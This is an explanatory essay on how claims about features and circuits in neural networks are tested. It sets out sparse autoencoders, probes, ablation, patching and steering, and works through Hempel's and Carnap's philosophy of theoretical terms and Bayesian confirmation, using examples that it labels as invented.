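# Confirming Features and Circuits in Neural Networks Through Their Indirect Consequences

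## Features, circuits and what cannot be read off a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers a network computes between input and output and try to work out which parts do what. Engineers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of weights, so researchers have to discover what the network has learned. A typical result is a claim such as "this neuron detects curves" or "this direction represents coffee".

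### Activations, neurons and directions

Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer that handles language cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out some rescaling, each layer makes two additions to the running list h:

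h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the positions in the text and carries information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Its inner numbers are called *neurons*. To compute each one, the MLP takes a weighted sum of the incoming list and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

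An *activation* is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of four thousand marks a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. A *direction* in that space assigns a fixed coefficient to each number. Multiplying each number by its coefficient and adding the results gives the projection, which measures how far the activation extends along the direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and all the others are 0.

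### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A *feature* is a property that researchers claim a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. Many neurons carry more than one feature, contrary to researchers' early hopes, and are called polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

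The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can have far more that are nearly so. If a network represents its features along such directions, the features interfere with one another somewhat, and every neuron helps represent several of them. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every feature to have its own.

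If activations are mixtures, one would like to unmix them. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. Write x for the activation. A common version is

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ|f|₁

The encoder, in the first line, subtracts an offset b_d, multiplies by the matrix W_e, adds a bias b_e and replaces negative values with zero. The result, f, lists one strength for each dictionary entry. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each strength by that entry's direction (a column of W_d), adds up the results and restores the offset. Training lowers the loss over many activations. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the strengths. Designers usually hold the columns of W_d at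 length one, since training could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions, without making f any sparser. The tutorial *An intuitive explanation of sparse autoencoders* notes that implementations differ in their biases and normalisation.

In a two-dimensional example, the dictionary holds three unit-length directions, (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the encoder uses the same three, with b_e = 0, b_d = (1, 2) and λ = 0.1. For the activation x = (−0.2, 3.6), subtracting the offset b_d leaves (−1.2, 1.6). Its projections on the three directions are −1.2, 2 and −0.56, so after ReLU f = (0, 2, 0). The decoder needs only one dictionary entry besides the offset to reconstruct x exactly, since (1, 2) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.2, 3.6), and the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The first coordinate of x changes with all three directions, which makes it a simple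 example of a polysemantic neuron.

Now suppose that the first two directions are both present with strength 1. The activation is then (1.4, 2.8), or (0.4, 0.8) without the offset. The encoder gives f = (0.4, 0.4, 0), the decoder returns (1.16, 2.32), and the loss rises to 0.368. The loss rises because the two directions overlap, which causes errors when both are active. This is why superposition needs features that are rarely present at the same time.

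The penalty on strengths also pushes training away from exact reconstruction. In the first case, a bias of −0.05 would lower the strength from 2 to 1.95, which makes the reconstruction slightly wrong but reduces the loss from 0.2 to 0.1975. Barez and colleagues call this effect shrinkage, and report that the version above now serves mainly as a baseline. Newer designs limit the number of active entries in other ways. For example, the Top-k SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

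Real dictionaries are much bigger. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report using an SAE to extract more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. But a large dictionary can still reconstruct activations poorly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

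Using an SAE also means assuming that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. The SAE returns strengths and directions without names, so a person or an automated pipeline must look through the passages on which an entry is most active and write a *label*, such as "fires on coffee".

### Circuits and the tools for studying them

Features describe what a network represents, while a *circuit* is a set of connected parts that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. The parts may be attention heads, MLPs or features, and the connections carry information between them. In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a well-known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its attention heads are called "name movers" because they appear to copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

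Researchers commonly judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*, meaning how closely it reproduces what the full network does on a chosen set of inputs. But two procedures can give the same outputs by different steps, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask that the intermediate stages of an explanation match the network's activations as well.

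Most of the evidence comes from four techniques. One is the *probe*, a simple classifier that is often a logistic regression. Researchers train it to predict some property of the input from the network's activations, without changing the network. If the probe predicts accurately on new inputs, the activations carry information about that property.

The other three techniques are *interventions*, deliberate changes to the network's internal state. *Ablation* removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the output hardly changes, the part may be idle on those inputs, or other parts may have compensated for its removal.

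*Activation patching* uses two inputs, such as a sentence about coffee and one about tea. The researcher records an activation while the network processes the coffee sentence, inserts it at the corresponding place while the network processes the tea sentence, and checks whether the output moves towards coffee.

*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to a network's activations to change its behaviour. A researcher might add the supposed coffee direction while the network writes about the weather, and see whether the text mentions coffee.

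### Four claims about one direction

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a strange science. The researcher has every weight and can record any activation exactly, repeat an experiment with identical results, and alter the network at any point to any precision. They compare the researcher to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move each atom at will. Yet these measurements do not include the variables that would explain the network's behaviour. They describe features as "unseen entities" that researchers must posit and then discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

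Better recording of a network's internals would not settle whether a label is right, because the label is a claim about what those internals stand for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal item that does the representing, and its *content*, what the item stands for. A direction is a vehicle, and we can print its coefficients. The label "this direction represents coffee" gives it a content by tying those numbers to something outside the network, but the same numbers might equally stand for hot drinks, cafés or the word "coffee".

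The sentence also runs together claims that need different evidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate the information that one can decode from a network, the information that the network uses, and the role that a part plays. With the bare arithmetic added at the bottom, that makes four claims about the coffee direction, in order of strength:

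1. One can compute it: for any input, there is a definite value for how far the activation extends along the direction.
2. It correlates with coffee: the value tends to be high when the text concerns coffee and low when it does not.
3. The network uses it: changing the value changes what the network does.
4. It plays the named role: it stands for coffee in the network's computation, and later steps depend on it for that reason.

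Computability is almost worthless as evidence because every direction has it, including one drawn at random. Correlation is measured on a set of texts, and it holds more widely only as far as that set is representative. If every coffee text in the sample is set in a café, a direction that tracks cafés will look like one that tracks coffee. Even a correlation that holds for all texts does not show that the information has any effect. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which networks encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

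*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) illustrates the gap between correlation and use. It studies in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Probes on the activations identified the task with 100% accuracy, but patching the activation at a single position transferred the task to another prompt in 0% of cases. Adding noise at any one of the example positions also did no harm. The task did transfer when the researchers patched nearly all the positions together. The network therefore relied on many copies of the information, and a claim that it uses the information has to specify where.

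Experiments can show that a network uses a direction even when the direction's label is wrong. Suppose a direction is labelled "coffee", and steering along it reliably makes the network write about coffee. A direction for hot drinks might have the same effect, if coffee is the hot drink that the training text mentions most, and so might a direction that merely raises the probability of the word. Hu and colleagues use an example from neuroscience to warn that the effects of an intervention can mislead. When experimenters suddenly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself contributes.

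To support a claim about what a part of a network does, Hu and colleagues ask researchers to name the operation it supposedly performs and work out from that where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. For the coffee direction, one might predict a high value on "espresso" and a low one on "tea", and a change in answers about caffeine but not about the weather.

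Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for an activation to represent a property. The first two, information and use, match the claims of correlation and use. The third, misrepresentation, requires that patching the information into an input that lacks the property can predictably make the network mistake that input for one that has it. A network that treats a cup of tea as coffee after such a patch seems to have made an error about coffee in particular. This condition brings the evidence closer to showing a role, but a patch that carries "hot drink with caffeine" along with "coffee" would also meet it.

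### What counts as a feature

Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers three working definitions: any function of the input, a property of the input that humans can interpret, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It favours the third, but admits that this definition is slightly circular and warns against settling on one too early. Oddly, under the third definition, whether a small network has a coffee feature would depend on what some larger network, perhaps one that nobody has trained, would do with its neurons.

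*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) instead defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations that cannot be separated into simpler factors. On this view, a coffee direction no longer counts as a feature if a larger dictionary replaces it with separate directions for espresso and instant coffee. Larger dictionaries often split directions this way, and whether a particular split is correct is a separate dispute.

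Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition allows such splitting, but because it requires causal relevance, nobody could strictly call the coffee direction a feature until an intervention had succeeded. Many published "features" lack that evidence and have only a label based on their most active examples.

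"Feature" is ambiguous in other ways too. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it may mean a neuron, a direction or a component of a circuit, and this ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Williams and colleagues add that it sometimes refers to the vehicle of a representation and sometimes to its content, so "the coffee feature" can mean either a list of coefficients or a property of the text. Partly to avoid this confusion, some researchers call the entries of an SAE's dictionary "latents". Sharkey and colleagues regard the lack of a satisfying formal definition as one of the field's most significant open questions, though they think even a confused concept can be useful in practice.

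## How claims about unobserved things are tested

Other sciences have also used central terms without an agreed definition. Physicists worked for a long time with "force" and "electron", which they could not define by anything they saw or measured directly. From the 1930s onwards, the logical empiricists Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, philosophers who wanted to tie the content of science to experience, worked out how such terms can still have testable content. On their account, the content comes from *interpretive links*, statements that connect a term to something measurable. Together with these links, a claim that uses the term yields *derived predictions*, which researchers can check.

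### Partial definitions

Carnap found that defining theoretical terms by tests fails even for "soluble in water", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* explains. Suppose the term means "if someone puts x into water, x dissolves". Standard logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is never met, so a piece of wood that nobody ever puts into water would count as soluble. Carnap instead proposed a *reduction sentence*: if someone puts x into water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This settles whether tested objects are soluble and leaves the question open for all others.

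Defining a feature by a test has the same flaw. If "direction d represents French" means "whenever the network processes French text, the projection on d is high", then every direction represents French in a network that never processes French text.

Leaving a term's meaning partly open also lets researchers add links to observation later. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, used the example of temperature. If "temperature" simply meant the reading of a mercury thermometer, the word would not apply below mercury's freezing point. If the reading is only a partial link, physicists can add other thermometers and still be talking about temperature. Hempel granted that they could also swap one definition for another without logical error. But scientists usually think of their criteria as symptoms of something that exists independently of those criteria, and he thought this attitude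 helped them find new connections.

Linking a feature to an additional test also makes an empirical claim. Suppose we say that a direction represents French if and only if it passes a correlation test, and also if and only if it passes a steering test. Then any direction that passes one test must pass the other. This may turn out to be false, and defining "represents French" this way doesn't make it true.

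Carnap pointed out in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37) that one can derive endlessly many predictions from a single statement, so the tests can never be complete. He concluded that repeated tests can confirm a statement about the world more and more but never fully verify it.

### Hempel's schema and the magnet

Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, wrote a theory as a pair:

T = (C, I)

C contains the theory's basic principles, which use its theoretical vocabulary. I contains the interpretive links, which connect that vocabulary to terms that scientists understood before the theory came along. His example is an elementary theory of magnetism applied to a metal bar:

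1. Iron filings cling to the bar.
2. The bar is a magnet. An interpretive link, which treats clinging filings as a sign of magnetism, leads from step 1 to here.
3. If someone breaks the bar in two, both halves are magnets, and their poles attract or repel each other. This follows from the principles in C, including the law that the parts of a magnet are magnets.
4. If someone hangs the halves close together on long thin threads, at the same height, they will turn until they lie in a straight line. Further links lead from magnetic attraction and repulsion to this visible result.

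Anyone can check steps 1 and 4 without knowing what a magnet is, while steps 2 and 3 use the theoretical term. If every step were a strict deduction, the theory would let us derive one measurable statement from another.

According to *What's Wrong with the Received View on the Structure of Scientific Theories?*, Hilary Putnam, Peter Achinstein and others raised two standard objections to this picture of theories. They argued that nobody had made "partial interpretation" precise, and that nobody could draw a satisfactory line between observational and theoretical terms. The second objection barely affects the version above, because Hempel required only that scientists already understand the terms and agree closely on how to use them, not that the terms apply to things we can see. Lutz (2024), in *On Hempel on Hempel*, shows that Hempel's 1958 essay already allowed this, and argues that Hempel's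 well-known break with the older picture in the 1960s changed much less than Hempel claimed.

In descriptions of a neural network, the terms already understood include "activation", "projection" and "output token probability", while "represents" is a theoretical term. "French text" is also already understood, since people who read French seldom disagree about what is French.

### The same steps for a French direction

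Suppose a researcher finds a direction d, of length one, in a middle layer of a language model. The following numbers are invented.

1. The projection on d exceeds 5 for 97 of 100 French passages and for 9 of 900 passages in other languages.
2. Direction d represents French text. The link is that a direction representing a property has high values where the property is present and low values elsewhere.
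3. If someone raises the value along d while the network processes an English passage, the later layers will compute as they would for French. This follows from a principle in C, that later layers use what a direction represents when they compute the next token.
4. If someone adds 8d to the activations while the network continues the English words "She opened the", the total probability of French words will rise. The link is that a network computing as it would for French gives French words a higher probability.

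Because d has length one, adding 8d raises the projection by exactly 8. This is arithmetic, but the claim that later layers will use the change as information about French requires a theory.

The same claim has other consequences, each with its own link and its own assumption about the case at hand.

| Interpretive link | Measurable prediction | Assuming that |
|---|---|---|
| The value is high for French on any subject | French recipes, contracts and poems all score above 5 | the passages are long enough to identify the language |
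| The value is low where French is absent | English articles about Paris score low, and so do Spanish recipes | the passages contain no French quotations |
| Later layers use the value to choose words | Ablating d during a French passage lowers the probability of French words | no other part supplies the same information |
| The value concerns the language and not the subject | Adding 8d to a question about Japan's capital changes the language of the answer but not the city | the added amount does not disrupt other computations |

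Even an arbitrary claim can easily be given measurable consequences, as an example in Hempel's 1958 essay shows. Hempel takes some established generalisations about learning, L, and an arbitrary set of sentences, P, such as the postulates of a non-Euclidean geometry, and connects them only with the statement "if P, then L". This "theory" implies every generalisation in L, but it would be absurd to call it a theory of learning. Hempel also required a good theory to bring logical order to the facts and suggest new laws. A label that someone writes after reading the twenty passages that activate a direction most strongly, and tests only on those passages, is not much better than Hempel's example.

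### From data up to theory

Hempel argued that none of the three steps in his schema is strictly deductive, although the schema looks that way. The first step is the inference from filings clinging to a bar to the conclusion that the bar is a magnet. The theory of magnetism contains no principle that every bar with filings clinging to it is a magnet. The bar might be lead with glue on it, or a magnet might be hidden under the board it lies on. Hempel called the move from data to a hypothesis that would explain them *theoretical ascent*, and held that no amount of theory makes it a deduction.

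The French direction might instead track accented letters, or Romance languages generally if the sample had little Spanish or Italian, just as a coffee direction might track cafés. Either hypothesis would explain the data in step 1. Better data can rule out particular alternatives, for example by including French text without accents, but the remaining hypothesis was still chosen because it explains the data.

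### From theory down to predictions

The converse link, that filings cling to any magnet, also has exceptions, and so does the step from the broken magnet to the hung halves. A strong magnetic field in the room may make the halves settle parallel to each other instead of in line, and a draught could also spoil the result. Even the purely theoretical step can fail, since a bar broken at a high temperature may lose its magnetism.

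Hempel called the missing assumption a *proviso*. It is the assumption that, in a given case, no factors are present that would affect the outcome, other than those already taken into account. It concerns what is actually there, whether or not anyone knows about it. Newtonian predictions of the motion of two stars need such a proviso, because the law of gravitation gives the pull between them but does not rule out friction, magnetism or some undiscovered force. Hempel preferred this wording to "other things being equal", which does not specify what the other things are or what they should be equal to.

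The French prediction also depends on provisos. Adding 8d may push the activation so far from its usual range that the network produces gibberish. Later attention heads may offset the change, or the prompt may contain an instruction to answer only in English. The last column of the table gives more examples, though no list could include every proviso.

Carnap suggested in 1956 that the links could be made probabilistic to allow for exceptions. A magnet would then attract filings with high probability, and occasional draughts would account for some of the cases where it doesn't. Hempel replied that scientific theories do not supply such probabilities. A theory of magnetism, for example, does not cover how often draughts occur in laboratories. He thought the same difficulty arises where no developed theory exists, such as when psychologists connect mental states with behaviour. Interpretability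 has a similar problem, because no theory of neural networks gives the probability that a direction representing French will pass a steering test.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose the researcher adds 8d and French words become no more likely. The prediction has failed, but d may still represent French, because a proviso may be false.

This resembles the better-known Duhem–Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. According to this thesis, a hypothesis has no testable consequences on its own. Researchers need many other hypotheses to derive a prediction, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these hypotheses is wrong. Carnap had already written in 1934, citing Duhem, that a test applies to the whole system of physics.

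The thesis allows that a large enough set of hypotheses will imply a measurable result, but Hempel argued that even a comprehensive set normally will not. Suppose the researcher adds three general hypotheses to the French claim: the language labels are correct, the code changes the intended layer, and later layers respond to directions in that layer. Together, these still do not imply that French words will become more likely in a particular run. The researcher must also assume that nothing else is interfering in that run, and no general theory includes that assumption.

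If researchers could always blame a failed prediction on an unmet proviso, no theory could ever be refuted. Hempel recognized this and used two historical cases to show what scientists do in practice. In the 19th century, Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. This explanation led to a new prediction, which was confirmed when they found Neptune.

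Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on tiny oil drops and found only whole multiples of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft did similar experiments and reported smaller charges. Millikan blamed dust on the drops, evaporation and weakening batteries. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such disturbances but still measured smaller charges, and nobody has fully explained his results. Physicists sided with Millikan because other laboratories could not generally reproduce Ehrenhaft's findings, while Millikan's ideas worked in quite different applications. Millikan had also recorded deviant measurements in his own notebooks and left them unpublished, sometimes without even guessing at the cause.

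An interpretability researcher who blames other attention heads for a failed test is in a better position to check this explanation than Millikan was. She can rerun the network exactly, look for heads whose output changed, and block the change. If French words then become more likely, her explanation has some support. If she cannot find any such heads, she is only using the explanation to protect the label.

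A prediction can also fail because the thing it assumes does not exist. Chemists once explained combustion by a substance called phlogiston, and might have blamed a failed prediction on something that disturbed its flow. Hempel observed that, since there is no phlogiston, there was never a proper proviso to violate. If a network does not represent French along any single direction, searching for whatever suppressed the French direction is equally misguided, and persistent failures should make researchers doubt the whole framework.

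### The theoretician's dilemma and the Ramsey sentence

If a theory only has to lead from measurable statements to other measurable statements, one can ask why it needs theoretical terms at all. The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that if an observable cause lawfully determines a hidden state, and that state lawfully determines observable behaviour, then a law connects the cause directly with the behaviour, and psychologists can skip the hidden state. Hempel generalised this into the *theoretician's dilemma*. According to this dilemma, theoretical terms are unnecessary whether or not they connect observable things, because a direct connection could replace them if they do, and they are useless if they don't.

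The dilemma is especially acute for neural networks because a researcher who has a network's weights already has the kind of direct law that a psychologist can only hope for. She can compute the output for any input without mentioning features.

There are general methods for removing theoretical terms from a theory. The logician William Craig proved that, under very mild conditions, one can construct a replacement theory that uses only the vocabulary already understood and allows exactly the same deductions in that vocabulary. But the replacement always has infinitely many postulates and gives no insight.

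Frank Ramsey's method is simpler. One replaces each theoretical term by a variable and asserts that something exists which satisfies the theory. Hempel's example is a small theory of white phosphorus. White phosphorus smells of garlic (G), dissolves in turpentine (T), in vegetable oils (V) and in ether (E), and burns the skin (S). It also has an ignition temperature of 30 °C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than this (F). The *Ramsey sentence* of this theory is

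∃φ ∃ψ ∀x [(φx → Gx ∧ Tx ∧ Vx ∧ Ex ∧ Sx) ∧ (ψx → Fx) ∧ (φx → ψx)]

The Ramsey sentence replaces the terms "white phosphorus" and "ignition temperature" with the variables φ and ψ. It means that there are two properties, φ and ψ, such that anything with φ has the five symptoms, anything with ψ bursts into flame in warm air, and anything with φ also has ψ. A Ramsey sentence has exactly the same observable consequences as the original theory. Hempel remarked that it only avoids naming hypothetical entities, since it still asserts that something of the kind exists.

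The Ramsey sentence of the French claim is that d has some property R, and that any direction with R passes the listed tests. R could simply be the property of being d. The sentence is therefore true if d passes the tests, and it no longer includes the idea that d *stands for* French. Anyone who thinks the label means more than this must provide further links, with further tests.

Hempel gave two replies to the dilemma, thirty years apart. In 1958 he argued that theories are useful for more than deduction. The phosphorus theory lists only what follows from being white phosphorus, so nobody can deduce from it that an object with the five symptoms will catch fire. But a chemist who finds all five independent symptoms has good reason to conclude that the object is white phosphorus and will catch fire. Craig's replacement for this theory consists entirely of logical truths and does not support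 that prediction. Hempel added that theoretical terms make a theory more economical and fruitful.

In *Provisoes*, Hempel challenged an earlier step in the dilemma. He now argued that, because of provisos, theories generally provide no deductive links between measurable statements, so Ramsey's and Craig's methods have none to preserve. Adding the proviso as a premise could restore these links, but the proviso would have to use only the vocabulary already understood, and usually it cannot. For example, "There are no other magnetic fields in the room" contains a theoretical term. Hempel thought this gave some support to realism, the view that theoretical entities really exist, since one has to check whether such a condition holds before using the theory.

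This second reply works only in part for neural networks. Researchers do state some provisos in theoretical terms, such as the assumption that no other direction represents French. But they can also record or freeze every other activation in the network, which lets them state many provisos as plain numbers. They can also compute the output from the weights without assuming anything about features. The case for talking about features therefore depends more on Hempel's 1958 reply, that such talk supports predictions about untried cases and does so economically. The weights give the output for one input at a time, whereas the claim about French, if true, covers recipes, contracts and poems that nobody has yet run through the network.

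### Is "feature" a theoretical term?

The philosopher Joseph Sneed proposed deciding which terms are theoretical by looking at how they are measured. According to a simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), a term is theoretical with respect to a theory T if and only if every method of determining what it applies to rests on some axiom of T. A method rests on an axiom if using the method would be unjustified were the axiom false. Force is theoretical with respect to classical mechanics because every way of measuring it uses Newton's laws or a law about a particular kind of force, but distance is not, because we can measure it without these laws.

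Reading an activation takes only arithmetic, so activations are not theoretical in this sense, at least with respect to any theory of features. Neither is the strength of an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which anyone can compute whatever they believe about the network. But calling that entry a *feature* of the network relies on the assumption, built into the autoencoder, that features are sparsely active directions. If a network instead represented French by a joint pattern over hundreds of directions, the autoencoder would still output strengths, but researchers would no longer have good grounds for treating its dictionary entries as features.

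However, Sneed's criterion covers *every* method, and other methods do not assume the whole theory of sparse directions. A logistic-regression probe for French looks for a single direction but makes no assumption about how many features are active at once. Patching whole activations from a French passage into an English one does not assume a direction. So "feature", in the broad sense of "a property that the network represents", does not meet the criterion with respect to the theory of sparse directions. It probably does with respect to a wider theory of representation, because even patching whole activations requires the assumption that the change in output reveals what the activation represented.

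We can only say "probably", because interpretability has no agreed axioms to check. That need not disqualify the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same allowance for evolutionary biology, which also lacks a complete set of axioms. Biologists decide whether two DNA sequences are homologous (descended from a common ancestor sequence) partly by counting the mutations that separate them, relying on a general principle about mutations and ancestry.

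Sneed pointed out a circularity in testing laws about terms such as force. Physicists must measure forces to test such a law, but they need a law about force to make the measurements. Interpretability researchers would face the same problem if they used a sparse autoencoder to find features and then cited those features as evidence that networks represent things sparsely. They can check part of this assumption independently by measuring the reconstruction error, which shows how well a sum of a few directions reproduces the activations. But a low error shows only that the activations can be rewritten this way, not that the network computes with those directions.

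A Ramsey sentence avoids the circularity because it requires only that *some* assignment of features satisfy all the principles together. Several quite different assignments might satisfy them equally well.

### How much a passed test supports a claim

Since neither the step up nor the step down is deductive, a test can only make a claim more or less probable. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. Write H for the claim and E for the result that the test is passed. Then

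odds of H after the test = odds of H before the test × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how often the claim passes the test when it is true with how often it passes when it is false.

Suppose a researcher gives the French claim a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 0.25. She then adds 8d to English passages and checks whether French words become more likely. The claim would pass this test 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a pass is weak evidence, raising the odds to 0.375 and the probability to only about 0.27.

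The 60% could arise as follows. Suppose that, if d does not represent French, there is a 60% chance that it represents Romance languages in general and a 40% chance that it represents nothing relevant. A Romance direction would pass 95% of the time, since French is a Romance language, and an irrelevant direction would pass 7.5% of the time. The overall chance of passing is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.6.

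She then makes the test stricter by requiring that French words become more likely while Spanish and Italian words do not. Suppose true claims still pass 90% of the time, but both kinds of false claim pass only 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, so a pass raises the odds to 4.5 and the probability to about 0.82. The stricter test uses the same intervention on the same direction, and is better only because it excludes the most likely rival explanation.

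Hempel's two difficulties each affect one term of the ratio. Rival explanations of the data keep P(E|not H) above zero. Provisos keep P(E|H) below one, so failing a test does not refute H. Failing the stricter test would lower the probability of H from 0.2 to about 0.03, and failing the weaker one to about 0.06.

The starting probability also matters. If the researcher had picked d from 1,000 candidates, only one of which represents French, and had no other evidence for d, she should have started with a probability of 0.001. Passing the stricter test would raise it only to 0.018, because about 50 of the 999 false candidates would also pass.

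All these numbers are invented. Real ones are hard to get because, as Hempel's objection to Carnap implies, a theory of features does not supply them. Researchers have to estimate them from experience, ideally by measuring how often false claims pass the test in networks where they already know the answer.

Scientists and philosophers disagree about which kind of evidence best separates true claims from false ones. Some rely on many independent predictions all being correct, as psychologists do when they place a trait in a "nomological network", a web of laws connecting it with other traits and with behaviour. Others trust intervention most. Like the philosopher Ian Hacking, they believe in an unobserved thing once people can manipulate it to produce effects elsewhere. A third group judges a claim by whether it helps people predict, repair or control a neural network better than they could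 without it.

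## Confirmation by many independent predictions

The case for molecules is the classic example of confirmation by many independent predictions. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of calculating Avogadro's number, roughly the number of molecules in two grams of hydrogen. Some used the jiggling of tiny grains in water, others the blue of the sky or the helium that radium gives off. All gave values between 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. Agreement between such different measurements would be hard to explain if molecules did not exist, even though a sceptic could dispute the assumptions behind any one method.

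Bayes' theorem shows why agreement between tests can be strong evidence. If several tests succeed or fail independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a true claim passes each of three tests 90% of the time and a false one passes each 30% of the time. Passing one test has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a claim's probability from 0.2 to 0.43. Passing all three has a combined ratio of 27, which raises it from 0.2 to 0.87. Each test is weak evidence alone, but a false claim would pass all three only 2.7% of the time.

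### A network of laws

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to check a test of something like anxiety when there is no better measure to compare it with. They proposed checking what else should be true if the test measured anxiety. Anxious people might sweat more under threat, do worse in difficult exams and score lower after taking a sedative. Laws like these connect a trait with measurements or with other traits, such as caution, and together they form what Cronbach and Meehl called a *nomological network*. They held that a trait has a place in science only if it belongs to such a network and at least some of its laws involve things we can observe.

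According to Cronbach and Meehl, a prediction may fail because the test does not measure the trait, the network of laws is wrong, or the experimenter designed the study badly. Hempel's view was similar, but Cronbach and Meehl added a standard for *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a test measures what it is said to measure. They judged it by the whole pattern of results and did not think any single number could express it.

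The interpretive links for the French direction form a small network of this kind, including links to French recipes and to the effect of ablation.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Passing several tests is weak evidence if everything passes them. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a matrix. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree, which they called *convergent validity*, and measurements of different traits should agree much less, which they called *discriminant validity*.

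Suppose a researcher has one candidate direction for French and another for legal language, and tests both on 500 passages. The first method reads the value along the direction. The second ablates the direction and records how far the probability of French words, or of legal terms, falls. These correlations across the passages are invented:

| | French, value | Legal, value | French, ablation | Legal, ablation |
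|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, value | 1 | | | |
| Legal, value | 0.35 | 1 | | |
| French, ablation | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1 | |
| Legal, ablation | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 1 |

The two methods agree about French (0.70) and about legal language (0.62). The correlations are much lower when one method measures French and the other measures legal language (0.15 and 0.12). Different properties measured by the same method correlate more than that (0.35 and 0.40), because each method's results also depend on things other than the property being measured. For example, in some passages the two most likely next words may be so close in probability that almost any ablation changes which one the model predicts.

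If the 0.40 were 0.80, the ablation results for French would match the ablation results for legal language better than they matched the values along the French direction. The researcher should then suspect that ablation mainly picks out fragile passages. Campbell and Fiske found this kind of problem in much of the published psychological data they examined, where the choice of method often affected the scores as much as the trait did.

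### Curve detectors

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to confirm a feature in this way. Between 2018 and 2021, they studied ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The neurons are in a layer called mixed3b, and each seemed to respond to curves at a particular orientation. This was surprising because InceptionV1 had learned only to sort photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Curves were also a convenient test case because they are easy to draw and the neurons are close enough to the input that the researchers could trace the whole computation back to the pixels.

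The researchers separated four claims: that the neurons fire because of curves themselves, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no unrelated second function; and that together they respond to curves in every orientation.

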